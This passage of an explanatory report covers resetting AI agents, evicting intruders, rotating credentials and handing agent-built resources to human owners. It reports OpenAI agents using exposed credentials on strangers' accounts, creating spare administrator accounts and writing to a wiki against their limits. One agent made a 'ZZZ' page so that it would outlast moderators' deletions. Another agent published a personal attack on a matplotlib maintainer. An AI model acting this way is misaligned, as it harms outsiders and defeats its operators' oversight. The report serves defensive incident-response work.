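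Cloudflare left these four credentials in place because staff mistakenly believed that nothing used them. That belief was a good reason to cancel them, since cancelling an unused credential breaks nothing. If the credential is in use after all, a program stops working and its owner complains, so the company learns who was using it.

The attacker began trying the credentials on 14 November and was reading the wiki and bug tracker a day later. Some of the tickets the attacker read were about rotating secrets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, so a team planning an eviction should keep the plan somewhere the intruder can't read it. On 16 November the attacker created a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's, as a spare in case Cloudflare removed the stolen one. On 22 November the attacker installed a remote-control program on the server.

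An automatic alert reached the security team at 16:00 UTC on 23 November. The team deactivated the stolen administrator account at 16:35, found and deactivated the spare account at 17:23, and blocked the attacker's known network addresses at 21:31. The attacker's last known activity came at 10:44 the next morning, 18 hours after the team deactivated the first account. The team removed the remote-control program at 11:59.

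Cloudflare found no sign that the attacker had reached customer data or its global network, and it credits its access controls, firewall rules and hardware login keys for this. But the attacker viewed 120 source-code repositories and packaged 76 of them for download. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the 76 had left the company, so it treated them as stolen.

Cloudflare carried out the larger credential rotation after the attacker had gone. From 27 November to 5 January, much of its technical staff worked on a project called "Code Red". They rotated more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the attacker, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in the global network. The attacker had failed to reach a server in a new data centre in São Paulo, but Cloudflare still sent the equipment there back to its manufacturers. Although the manufacturers found nothing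 wrong, Cloudflare replaced the hardware.

Cloudflare's knowledge of the attack came from its logs, and Code Red was meant to guard against anything the logs hadn't recorded. The security company CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, so much of the project was probably unnecessary in hindsight. Revoking four more credentials in October would have kept this attacker out with almost no effort.

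### Trivy's staggered rotation

Trivy is a free program that checks software for security weaknesses. Many companies run it automatically whenever they build their own software, often on machines that also hold their passwords and keys. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, describes three rounds of trouble in Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026):

1. In late February 2026, attackers took a powerful access token from the project's automated build system. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and rotated its credentials.
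2. On 19 March, attackers used credentials that still worked to publish altered versions of Trivy and two related tools, which stole secrets from the machines that ran them. The team detected the attack about three hours later, although one altered tool stayed available until the next morning.
3. On 22 March, after the team thought it had contained the attack, the attackers published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal source code public.

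The team rotated its credentials over a few days in early March instead of cancelling them all at once. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes this rotation as "not atomic". An attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new secrets as the team created them.

To see how this defeats a rotation, suppose an attacker has stolen a project's build token, which can read the project's store of secrets, and its publishing key, which is in that store.

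| Day | What the team does | What the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Cancels the publishing key and saves a new one in the store | The old build token |
| Tuesday | Nothing | The old build token, and the new publishing key it gave access to |
| Wednesday | Cancels the build token and issues a new one | The new publishing key |

By Wednesday evening the team has replaced every credential and none of the old ones work, but the attacker can still publish software in the project's name. A checklist of replaced credentials would not reveal this remaining access.

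The team could have avoided this by replacing the build token first. In general, let *N(s)* be the time when the team stores a new secret *s*, and let *A(s)* be the set of old credentials that can read the place where it is stored. As before, *V(c)* is the time when the revocation of credential *c* has taken effect everywhere. If the attacker may hold any of the old credentials, a safe rotation requires:

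*N(s)* > *V(c)* for every new secret *s* and every *c* in *A(s)*

In the example, the new publishing key is stored on Monday and the build token works until Wednesday, so the rotation fails the test. A team can meet the condition by starting with the credentials that can read other credentials. If two credentials can each read the other's replacement, no order works, and the team has to cancel both before issuing either replacement. Programs that depend on them stop until the replacements are issued, which tempts teams to stagger the rotation. Even a rotation that meets the condition fails if the attacker has left a program running that can read the store.

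OSV presents the staggered rotation as fact and the theft of new secrets only as a possibility. The same wording appears in the US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-33634 Detail*, and in the project's own advisory, copied in GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*, so the three records count as one source. Aqua Security describes the rotation as "not fully comprehensive", which could also mean that the team missed a credential, as Cloudflare did. Both the oversight and the theft may have happened.

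Aqua Security doesn't explain how the attackers returned on 22 March, when two new malicious versions appeared on Docker Hub. Three days earlier, the attackers had tried to steal more of the project's credentials, including some for Docker Hub. A successful theft would explain their return, but Aqua Security lists the theft as unconfirmed.

The Trivy project eventually reset everything, and itaysk (2026) announced on its behalf in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* that no previously issued credential still worked. itaysk also acknowledged that the initial response had been inefficient.

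Aqua Security told Trivy users who might have run a malicious version to replace every secret it could have reached. On a developer's own computer, the malicious version could also install a background service that started a second program. Installing a safe version of Trivy would not remove that service, so users had to look for it and delete it separately.

### The official order of an eviction

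The most detailed public instructions came out of an earlier case. In 2020, intruders added malicious code to SolarWinds Orion, a program for managing networks, and used it to enter several US government agencies. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, from May 2021, tells agencies to complete its steps in order. In shortened form, they are:

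1. Find out which systems and credentials the intruder could have reached.
2. Disconnect the network from the internet, which CISA expects to last three to five days.
3. Reset the Windows domain's main key twice, and remove known malicious programs while waiting between the resets.
4. Rebuild the machines that the intruder altered.
5. Replace all passwords, keys and other secrets.
6. Secure the cloud administrator accounts, then revoke all existing cloud tokens.
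7. Restart every machine, check that each step is complete everywhere, and keep unfinished machines off the network.
8. Report the remaining risk to senior leaders, reconnect, and watch for the intruder's return for weeks.

To find the scope of an intrusion, an agency lists the credentials on an affected server, then the systems those credentials accessed, much like the repeated log search in the previous section. If the agency can't confirm that all of this activity was harmless, CISA advises it to assume that the intruder has the most powerful credentials on the server. Scoping comes before removal because an intruder who loses one account learns of the investigation and may still have another.

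Cloudflare removed accounts as it found them, before it had determined the full extent of the intrusion. That was defensible because the attacker had just added the stolen account to a group of administrators and could have done more damage during a long investigation. CISA wrote its guidance for intruders who might have had access for months, in which case watching them for a few more days adds less harm.

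An organisation can't replace thousands of passwords "at once", but disconnecting the network first has much the same effect, because an intruder who can't reach the network can't read the new ones. CISA allows an organisation to disconnect only the compromised machines and accounts if it can identify all of them with confidence. Disconnecting the rest would then add disruption for little benefit.

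CISA's *Reset User Account Passwords (CM0033)* warns that resetting everyone's password can overwhelm a helpdesk, and mentions doing it in stages. Staging conflicts with acting at once, but an ordinary employee's password seldom gives access to other people's new passwords. Delay is more dangerous for administrator and service accounts.

When systems are rebuilt after an intrusion, CISA advises checking the software on network devices against the manufacturer's published fingerprints and, if possible, installing a fresh copy. Backups made after the intruder arrived may contain the intruder's changes. CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates (CM0073)* (2025) likewise warns administrators not to use backup copies of login certificates that were kept on the affected servers.

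Those certificates contain the keys that sign login tokens, so an intruder who steals a key can keep making tokens, as a model did at OpenAI in July 2026. CISA's steps are to create a new certificate, remove the old one, confirm it is gone, send the new one to every service that relies on it, and then revoke the tokens that renew logins. Services that haven't received the new certificate may reject valid logins, so the company should expect an outage.

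### Why a Windows domain key needs two resets

In a Windows domain (a group of computers with shared accounts), a central server, the domain controller, gives each user a *ticket* at login. The user's computer shows this ticket to access files, email and other services. The domain controller protects tickets with a key made from the password of a special account, `krbtgt`. Anyone who steals that key can forge tickets for any user, including an administrator.

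Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* explains that the account keeps its two most recent passwords. A single reset therefore leaves the stolen one in place:

| Stage | Passwords the account keeps | Does a ticket forged with password B work? |
|---|---|---|
| After the theft of B | B and A | Yes |
| After the first reset | C and B | Yes |
| After the second reset | D and C | No |

Keeping the previous password lets people go on using tickets they received before a reset. It also helps when a company has several domain controllers, since the new password takes time to reach them all. Microsoft requires a ten-hour wait between the resets, which matches the default maximum lifetime of a ticket. A company that has set a longer lifetime has to wait longer. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice (CM0050)* (2025) adds that the wait lets the first reset reach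 every domain controller, and warns that some non-Windows computers may be unable to get new tickets until their old ones expire.

The wait creates the same opening as Trivy's staggered rotation. An intruder who still has access between the resets could steal password C, which the account still keeps after the second reset. This is a good reason to disconnect the network first, as CISA's order requires.

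Some operating systems also store the previous password of a local administrator account, according to CISA's *Reset Credentials for Local Administrator Accounts Twice (CM0126)* (2025), so those passwords need two resets too. Old API keys can also remain valid after a new key is issued. Many services let a customer have two keys at once so that programs can switch over without interruption, and the old key works until someone deletes it.

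### How an agent differs from an intruder

Evicting a human intruder and resetting an agent involve many of the same clean-up tasks. CISA's list of 152 countermeasures includes removing cron jobs, ending suspicious processes, rotating API keys and finding unauthorised virtual machines, and the ticket company's engineer needs to do all of these. Choosing the right steps and their order is harder. Jermaine Roebuck of CISA told MeriTalk that organisations have struggled with this for years.

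An agent's operator has some advantages that Cloudflare lacked. The operator can usually stop the model, owns the machines and most of the logs, and has a transcript to start from. An intruder also hides on purpose. Cloudflare's attacker disguised the spare account as an employee's and, apart from briefly testing the access, stayed away for almost three days. An agent that rents a server to process old orders normally has no reason to hide the server.

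An operator can stop an AI agent's model first and then work out the scope of what the agent did. A company dealing with a human intruder may do the reverse, letting the intruder continue for a while so that it can find every way in before the intruder notices. A stopped model can't notice the investigation, so the operator loses nothing by stopping it first. Programs that the agent left running can still act, but they will follow their code and not invent a new plan.

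In other ways an agent is harder to deal with. Its operator may have deliberately given it wide access, so its actions don't stand out. Cloudflare's alert went off when an account was added to a group of administrators, but if an agent's job included managing accounts, the same change could look like ordinary work. Agents can also act much faster. Cloudflare's attacker viewed 120 repositories in about a day, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged thousands of actions a day. If rotating secrets takes several days, an agent has far more chances than a person to read a new one.

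Evicting an intruder is also different because the aim is to keep them out, whereas an operator usually resets an agent so it can go back to work. The new instance often gets the same project folder, so a key forgotten there is riskier than one forgotten somewhere the new instance never reads.

The comparison with human intruders fits best when the agent has followed someone else's instructions. For example, the customer whose comment misled the ticket company's agent is outside the company, may have kept whatever the agent sent, and can try again after the reset. The comparison also fits when a model evades its limits on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they created spare administrator accounts.

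### What to keep for a routine reset

Code Red occupied much of Cloudflare's technical staff for more than a month, so a full eviction like that would be impractical for an agent that the operator resets every evening. But the rules take much less work to follow when they cover one agent with its own credentials instead of a whole company.

| Rule | At a routine reset | After a prompt injection, or if the agent evaded its limits |
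|---|---|---|
| Scope before removing | Stop the run, then check the inventory against the systems' own records | Also search the logs for every credential the agent could have read |
| Act everywhere at once | Cancel all the agent's credentials before issuing new ones | Cut the affected machines off from the network first |
| Replace signing keys | Skip this unless the agent had access to one | Replace any signing key the agent could have read |
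| Rebuild from known-good sources | Start a new sandbox from an image made before the run | Also rebuild any shared server the agent could change |
| Watch for return | Search once for use of the old credentials | Keep alerts on the old credentials for weeks |

How long rebuilding takes depends mostly on where the agent ran. Creating a new sandbox takes seconds or minutes. The ticket company's agent ran on the engineer's laptop, and reinstalling a laptop can take a day, which is too long for every reset but reasonable after the prompt injection. Taking the ticket shop offline for three to five days would be excessive. Disconnecting the laptop and the rented server for an hour would give the engineer most of the same protection.

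Rotating the credentials in the right order takes no extra work. The payment token can create API keys, so the engineer should revoke it before deleting the key that the agent made. Otherwise, a leftover program could use the token to create another key. Similarly, if the colleague saves the new database password in the same settings file while one of the agent's programs is still running on that computer, the program can read it.

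## State held by outsiders that an operator cannot delete

Even if the ticket company's engineer revokes every credential and rebuilds every machine, the email with the sales summary will still be in a stranger's inbox. The company can ask the recipient to delete it but can't verify that they did.

| What the agent left | Who can undo it | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| An account at another company | That company, or the operator if it can still sign in | Close the account or request closure, and ask what data the company will keep |
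| A sent message | Nobody, once someone has read it, though the recipient can delete a copy | Send a correction, request deletion, and warn anyone the message could harm |
| Published code | The publishing account's owner or the host, but each person with a copy controls that copy | Withdraw the release, publish a warning, and revoke any secret in it |
| A payment | The recipient, by refunding it; sometimes the payer's bank | Cancel it if it is still pending, otherwise request a refund or dispute it |
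| A task given to a person or another agent | The person doing the work, or the other agent's operator | Withdraw the request in writing, and settle up for work already done |
| A program on a public blockchain | Usually nobody, unless its author built in a way to stop it | Use the stop function, move any remaining money, and warn users |

A public blockchain is a record shared by many independent computers, so no single company can remove an entry. A program stored there runs whenever someone pays to call it. Some programs have an owner who can use a private key to pause them or withdraw money. If the only copy of that key is in the agent's sandbox, no one can do either after the sandbox is destroyed. The engineer should therefore search the sandbox first for such keys and for passwords to any accounts the agent opened elsewhere.

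A reset can be complete even if the operator lists some items as beyond reach. A useful entry names who holds the item, what the operator asked the holder to do, and how the holder answered.

### Rollback and compensation

*Rollback* returns a system to its state before an action, as though the action had never happened. *Compensation* is a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one, and both actions remain on the record.

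Suppose the ticket company's agent changes the price of a concert from $40 to $4 at 14:00. The engineer notices five minutes later, before anyone has bought a ticket, and restores the company's database from a copy made at 13:55. Nothing else has changed since then, so the rollback is complete.

Now suppose the engineer notices at 15:00, after 25 customers have paid $4 each. Restoring the 13:55 copy would correct the price but also delete the 25 orders. The payment firm would still have a record of the payments, and the customers would still have their confirmation emails. Instead, the engineer has to change the price back by hand and then compensate for the sales. The company could cancel the tickets and refund 25 × $4 = $100. The customers would then lose tickets they thought they had, and the company would lose $7.50 if the payment firm keeps a fee of 30 cents per sale. Or the company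 could honour the tickets and forgo 25 × $36 = $900. A person should make that choice, because it depends on what the company owes its customers.

A rollback restores the state that existed before the agent acted. A compensation produces a different state that the people affected can accept. Rollback requires control over everything the action changed, and the ticket company lost that control when the first ticket was sold.

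Issuing refunds, like deleting cloud resources, requires credentials separate from the agent's. If the reply to a refund request is lost and the engineer resends the request, the customer may receive the money twice. To prevent this, many payment firms accept a unique key with each request and ignore later requests with the same key.

Many incidents need both a rollback and a separate remedy for effects that a rollback cannot reverse. During the July 2026 intrusion, one of OpenAI's agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code. According to OpenAI, the branch was deleted and nothing was merged, which rolled back the proposal. But the proposal had already triggered an automatic job that sent a signal over the network, and deleting the branch could not recall that signal.

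*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives similar examples. A developer can reverse a change to a shared code repository, but other people may already have copied a public release. An airline's agent can easily correct a shopping cart, but a nonrefundable ticket may require compensation.

The same study reviewed 63 public artefacts about agent systems: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of these, 40 clearly described the tools an agent acts through, and 37 clearly described how the system records its actions. Only two, both research papers, clearly described recovery or rollback. To count, an artefact had to describe a way to undo, compensate for, pause or repair an outside effect, so retrying a failed task did not qualify. Another 38 described recovery in part, for example by mentioning snapshots without specifying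 which effects they could reverse.

Shi and DiFranzo warn that this is not a prevalence estimate. The systems may have controls that their makers never described, and some of the papers were about other subjects. The researchers also chose the sources for their detail instead of sampling them at random, and they report no independent check of the coding. Still, the review suggests that an operator can seldom learn from public documents which of an agent's actions are reversible. Operators may want to ask the vendor, or test with a harmless action, before the agent starts work.

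### The four outside services in July 2026

OpenAI's agents used accounts that belonged to strangers, so OpenAI could not simply close them. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had found publicly exposed credentials and used them on four accounts at four services during the Hugging Face incident:

| Account | How the agents used it | What remained to clean up |
|---|---|---|
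| First | As a relay for outgoing traffic and a place to prepare files | Anything the agents left there, and the way in |
| Second | To store data | The stored files and the exposed credential |
| Third and fourth | Read only, and not to further the attack on Hugging Face | The exposed credentials |

The owners of the accounts that agents only read still need to know what the agents saw. The credentials also remained public, so anyone else could have used them until the owners replaced them.

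OpenAI did not name the four services. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that one of them was Modal, the sandbox provider, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's August technical report describes two outside services in detail but does not match them to the four accounts.

From 9 to 13 July, agents kept credentials, data and attack files in an account at a storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI found the account while investigating the theft of its package store's signing key. The theft involved a file stored publicly on the platform, and analysis of that file led to a single user's account. OpenAI then began what it calls a controlled process to preserve the public files and remove them. Preserving them first mattered because they contained the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two companies' investigations.

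The account also held its rightful owner's work, so deleting it would have destroyed more than the agents' files. One agent had added a label to an existing software repository. The owner needed a list of the agents' changes to separate them from the original work.

The other service was Modal, where agents took over a customer's program and used it as a relay. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left the program open to anyone on the internet, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) includes a statement that the vulnerability was in the customer's code, not Modal's infrastructure.

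Modal's customer was probably the relay and Organization 1 was probably the storage account, because their roles match. The match isn't perfect, since OpenAI attributed all four cases to exposed credentials and the Modal customer's program did not require a login.

Ending the relay involved three parties. OpenAI could stop its agents, but entering the customer's container to clean it would have been another intrusion. Modal could suspend the container. The customer had to close the open access and rebuild the program from a clean copy. OpenAI also had to ask the owners of the accounts its agents had entered, or the services, to replace the exposed credentials and remove what the agents had left. It promised to keep notifying service owners directly, but published no list of its requests or the owners' replies.

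An owner who receives such a notice can act much faster if it lists the account, the times of access, and everything the agents read or changed. The operator may be the only one with that information, because a request made with a valid credential looks normal in the service's own log.

The agents also used text-sharing sites, screenshot services and similar tools that are open to anyone. OpenAI found no compromised accounts there. But anything the agents left there stays up until the site removes it, which can take months, as with the link-shortening service described earlier.

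### Clean-up by people who did not know whose agents they were

In May and June 2026, another group of OpenAI agents left about 18,000 posts on a German-language wiki that volunteers had barely touched in ten years. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) say they believe these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. The wiki agents were supposed to read the web without writing to it, but they used the site to share answers to timed research tasks.

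The wiki's administrators had to clean up without help. A moderator first did so on 2 June, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). The agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June, an agent noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

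The wiki's administrators could delete pages, but only OpenAI could stop the agents writing them. The edits stopped on 22 June, then resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened, because addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki the day before the edits first stopped.

Deletion did not erase much either. The wiki keeps a history of all but the shortest edits, and the researchers used it to rebuild nearly all the deleted pages. They published the rebuilt pages with personal information removed, so there is now a second public copy that the wiki's administrators don't control. The evidence in the few pages they couldn't recover is lost.

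Other sites became known only because outsiders searched for them. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports traces on at least 12 more. At Vanderbilt University, agents' requests had written one person's access key for an FBI crime-statistics service into a publicly readable log. Vanderbilt had to remove the log and the key's issuer had to cancel the key, but neither would know to act unless someone told them.

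Site owners may not respond even when notified. Reuters contacted the owners of several small affected sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, and none replied. Larger organisations have staff who can investigate, but a teacher with an old wiki does not. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes how the foundation behind Wikipedia found edits that OpenAI agents had attempted, none of which it had published, and the agents' notes in a public note-taking tool. An operator that knows its agents wrote on a small site should send the owner a list of the affected pages and offer to pay for the clean-up.

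### A personal attack with no known operator

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, proposed a small code change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project reserved such simple tasks for human newcomers. According to Shambaugh, the agent then researched the maintainer's past work and published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and prejudice.

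The project's maintainers could close the proposal, explain their policy, and hide comments or lock the discussion on the project's public page, but they could not delete the blog post, which was on the agent's own site, hosted by GitHub. The unknown operator or GitHub could have deleted it, as could the agent while its credentials worked. Shambaugh could only report the post to GitHub, ask the operator to come forward, and publish a reply.

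The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed public. The apology compensated only weakly for the attack, because people who had read the first post would not necessarily see the second. By then, news reports and discussion sites had also spread the story, and deleting the original post would not have changed them.

Someone eventually came forward anonymously as the operator. If that person had earlier destroyed the agent's machine, and with it the only login for the account, GitHub alone could have removed the post.

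Removing the post may not be the best remedy, because it was evidence of what the agent had done. A correction at the top of the original page would have reached future readers and preserved the record. Shambaugh initially had only the agent's name. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving affected people an identifier for the agent's action, the name of the responsible organisation, and a way to request a correction.

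### Effects in other people's records and habits

An agent's output can continue to affect people after others have copied it into their own records. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that withdrawing an AI system begins a new stage of responsibility, because its effects persist in the institutions that used it. Frimpong divides this "debris" into six types:

- lost trust in the organisation (legitimacy debris)
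- unresolved responsibility (accountability debris)
- lost human skill (capability debris)
- distorted records (data debris)
- routines built around the system (procedural debris)
- lasting harm to disadvantaged people (equity debris)

Frimpong's stronger example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments. Switching off the algorithm did not cancel the debts or correct the families' records.

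The other example is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after the tool learned to mark down applications from women. Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards, so Frimpong is inferring the debris in that case.

Neither system was an agent of the kind this report covers. Lost skills or trust matter more when an organisation retires a system than when it resets one overnight, but distorted records matter in both cases. Suppose the ticket company's agent had marked 30 customers as likely fraudsters in the payment firm's system. The firm might keep declining their cards after the reset. The engineer would have to ask the firm to correct the 30 records, find out whether it had passed them on, and tell the customers.

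Frimpong proposes a decommissioning checklist that includes freezing the record of past decisions, repairing harm and naming someone responsible for what remains. Organisations have an incentive to skip this work because it may expose them to blame, so Frimpong expects it to need outside enforcement, such as through regulation or purchasing rules.

### What the law can and cannot do

An agent can give tasks to other agents, and these sub-agents may keep working after it is stopped. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that revoking an agent's legal authority should also end the authority of every agent below it. Each agent would be on a public register and tied to a person or company, and software at each participating business would check an agent's authority before the agent acts. When the operator revoked the main agent's authority, the system would cancel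 every credential derived from it, without separate instructions for each sub-agent.

A business that hasn't received the revocation would stop accepting the credential when it expires. An unauthorised copy of an agent would have no valid credential of its own. But the scheme binds only participating businesses, so it would not have stopped agents from writing on a volunteer wiki. Contracts under the scheme may also give the other side time to fix a problem before revocation takes effect, which would be too slow after a prompt injection. Blycha and colleagues list testing the design in practice among their open questions.

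The proposal addresses an old problem in the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. In common-law countries, ending an agent's *actual authority* does not by itself end their *ostensible authority*, the authority they appear to have. Someone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the change may still hold the principal to the deal. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man had presented his wife to a trader as having authority to buy on his behalf. He later became insane, which ended her actual authority, but he still had to pay for goods the trader supplied without knowing of his insanity.

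Suppose the ticket company's agent has ordered posters from the same printer for months. The company revokes its authority on Monday, and on Tuesday a leftover sub-agent orders another $600 worth. If a court applied the same rule to software, the company might have to pay. It could avoid this by telling the printer on Monday. Operators should notify regular suppliers as part of the reset, as well as revoking tokens. Blycha and colleagues would let contracts treat an electronic revocation as notice, but it would count as notice to anyone without such a contract only if legislation provided for it.

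In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It is still disputed whether operators should be liable even when they took reasonable care.

After an agent has acted, a court can decide who bears the loss. It can award damages, require a refund, or order a person or host within its jurisdiction to remove material. Parties can also agree in advance on a sum payable for a particular breach. None of these remedies can make a recipient forget an email or retrieve every copy of published code. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company lacked adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. A judgment could impose consequences on OpenAI but could not undo the agents'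 access to the data they read.

A claim also needs a defendant and evidence. While the matplotlib agent's operator was unknown, Shambaugh could not have served a claim on that person. An operator that deletes its logs during a reset can leave an injured outsider similarly unable to show whose agent caused the harm.

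## Handing agent-created resources to human owners

Some of the resources an agent creates are worth keeping. Staff may depend on a service it built, or a database it set up may hold records that exist nowhere else. At the ticket company, the finance manager wants the nightly sales figures, so the engineer needs a way to keep the job running after revoking the agent's access.

A job that signs in as the agent works only while the agent's identity is active. If the engineer disables the identity, the report stops, the manager complains, and someone may turn the identity back on. In Microsoft's system, re-enabling an agent's identity restores its access and its ability to get tokens, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, so restoring the report this way would also restore everything else the agent was allowed to do. A handover avoids this by giving the job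 a human owner and its own credential.

### Owners and sponsors in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra is a directory in which companies keep their staff accounts. Its Agent ID feature adds a separate type of identity for agents, created from a template called a *blueprint*. Microsoft divides responsibility for each agent between two main roles:

| | Owner | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The agent's settings and credentials | The agent's purpose, and whether the company still needs it |
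| Who can hold the role | People and programs, but not groups | People and some types of group |
| Required when someone creates the agent | No | Yes, at least one |
| Can disable or delete the agent | Yes | Yes, but an owner or administrator can restore it |
| Can re-enable or restore the agent | Yes | No |

The rule in the last row is recent. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that until September the documentation said sponsors could enable an agent. The new rule suits a reset because a sponsor who misses a report can't switch the old agent back on. But owners are optional, so if an agent has only a sponsor, an administrator has to reverse any mistake.

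An owner can also be a program, which is useful when another system manages many agents automatically. An agent can therefore have an owner on record but no person looking after its credentials.

If a signed-in user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, that user normally becomes the sponsor. The consultancy Simform points out that in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the sponsor is therefore usually whoever built the agent. That person understands the agent but may leave the company before the agent is retired.

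### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to an agent when its sponsor leaves. Its management guide describes an automatic transfer to the sponsor's manager. But its instructions for sponsor workflows list the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to a workflow for departing staff, and the task requires the departing person to have a manager on record. Another guide, *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, warns that without these workflows the agents "silently transfer".

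Simform interprets the instructions to mean that sponsorship transfers only if an administrator has set up the task. In its hypothetical example, a finance manager builds an agent and resigns six months later, but the agent keeps running under the manager's name. Simform sells help with such problems, but its interpretation fits the detailed instructions better than the management guide does. A company can test this by making a test account the sponsor of a harmless agent, removing the account, and checking who the sponsor is afterwards.

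Even a successful transfer may give the agent to a manager who has never heard of it. The transfer moves only the sponsorship, so someone has to replace a departing owner separately. The best time to make both changes is before the person leaves, while they can still explain what the agent does. A sponsor can name a successor without an administrator's help. Making a group the sponsor also prevents a gap, although each member may assume that another is overseeing the agent.

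Ping Identity, another supplier of identity software, has a comparable procedure for people's accounts, though not specifically for agents. When an employee leaves, the workflow in its *User offboarding workflow example* makes the employee's current or former manager the owner of the employee's applications and entitlements. It therefore transfers technical ownership, which Microsoft's sponsorship task does not. Like Microsoft's task, it runs only if an administrator has built the workflow, and it chooses the new owner by rank instead of by knowledge of the application.

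### Finding agents without an owner

Any user in a company's Entra directory can open the list of agents and add a column for owners and sponsors. Blank entries are easy to spot, but a listed name may belong to someone who has left, so an administrator should compare the names with the current staff list. Rencore, which makes governance software, treats an identity with no registered owner as a risk because misuse may go unnoticed. Owners are optional in Entra, so checking for missing owners there will flag many agents whose sponsors are doing their job.

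Microsoft also offers a free policy, still in preview, for agents that have stopped running. It warns an agent's owners and sponsors after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent's identity at 90 days and deletes it at 455 days. Administrators can't change these periods, but they can exclude chosen agents and name a fallback contact for agents with no owner or sponsor. Bradley (2026), in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*, recommends turning the policy on, even though Microsoft advises against using preview features for live work.

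The main risk is to agents that rarely run. Suppose an agent prepares the annual accounts and last ran on day 0. The policy disables it on day 90, so its next run fails on day 365. An owner then has 90 days to notice and re-enable it before the policy deletes it. That is probably enough time for the annual accounts, but excluding the agent from the policy in advance would avoid the failure.

Inactivity is also the wrong test for an agent whose leftover jobs are still running. If the ticket company's job signed in with an Entra agent identity at 2 a.m. every night, the identity would presumably never count as inactive, even if nobody had given the agent a task for a year. Asking a person whether the agent is still needed would catch this. In May 2026, a Microsoft employee wrote on an event page by Emily_Perina (2026) that companies had to do such checks manually. According to the change log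 *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Microsoft has since documented preview policies that ask for periodic reconfirmation and set a minimum number of sponsors. Companies need a paid licence for these policies.

### How often companies retire their agents

The best available figures on forgotten agents come from the security vendor Arrakis, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that 76 percent of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days and 44 percent had not run for 180. The 76 percent includes agents that run once a quarter, so the 44 percent is a better guide to how many the companies had forgotten, although some of those may be waiting for an annual task.

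About a quarter of the dormant agents could still be started by an unsigned request from outside the company. An agent started this way has the same access as before because its credentials and connections are still in place. Arrakis also found that 19 percent of agents used non-expiring keys or tokens written into their settings. Its chief executive says this happens because "in most companies nobody owns it".

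Arrakis sells security for agents, and its customers are not a random sample of companies. They may have more agents than most, or have bought its product because they already had a problem. Still, the figures come from records of what agents did, so they are stronger evidence than staff's impressions of what their company does.

Survey responses also suggest that agents are often retired informally. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, found that only 21 percent of respondents had formal processes for decommissioning agents. The survey report calls the resulting build-up of unneeded agents with working credentials "retirement debt", according to SecurityBrief UK. The association surveyed 418 people working in IT and security online in January 2026, according to The Paypers. Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, commissioned the survey.

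About 88 people, or 21 percent, said that their organisation had a formal process. Such a process could involve anything from deleting the agent's account to tracing every server it rented, so the 21 percent may include companies that would fail to find a job like the ticket company's nightly one. The figure may also leave out small companies that retire their agents carefully but haven't written the procedure down.

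An earlier survey suggests that the problem starts when companies create agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports that 78 percent of organisations lacked policies for creating AI identities. The association ran the survey with Oasis Security, another vendor that benefits if the result worries companies. A company that doesn't record who requested an agent will have trouble finding someone to take over the agent's work.

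### Handing over the nightly job

The ticket company's job still starts on the engineer's laptop every night, but it fails because the engineer revoked its API key at the start of the reset. The engineer can hand it over in seven steps:

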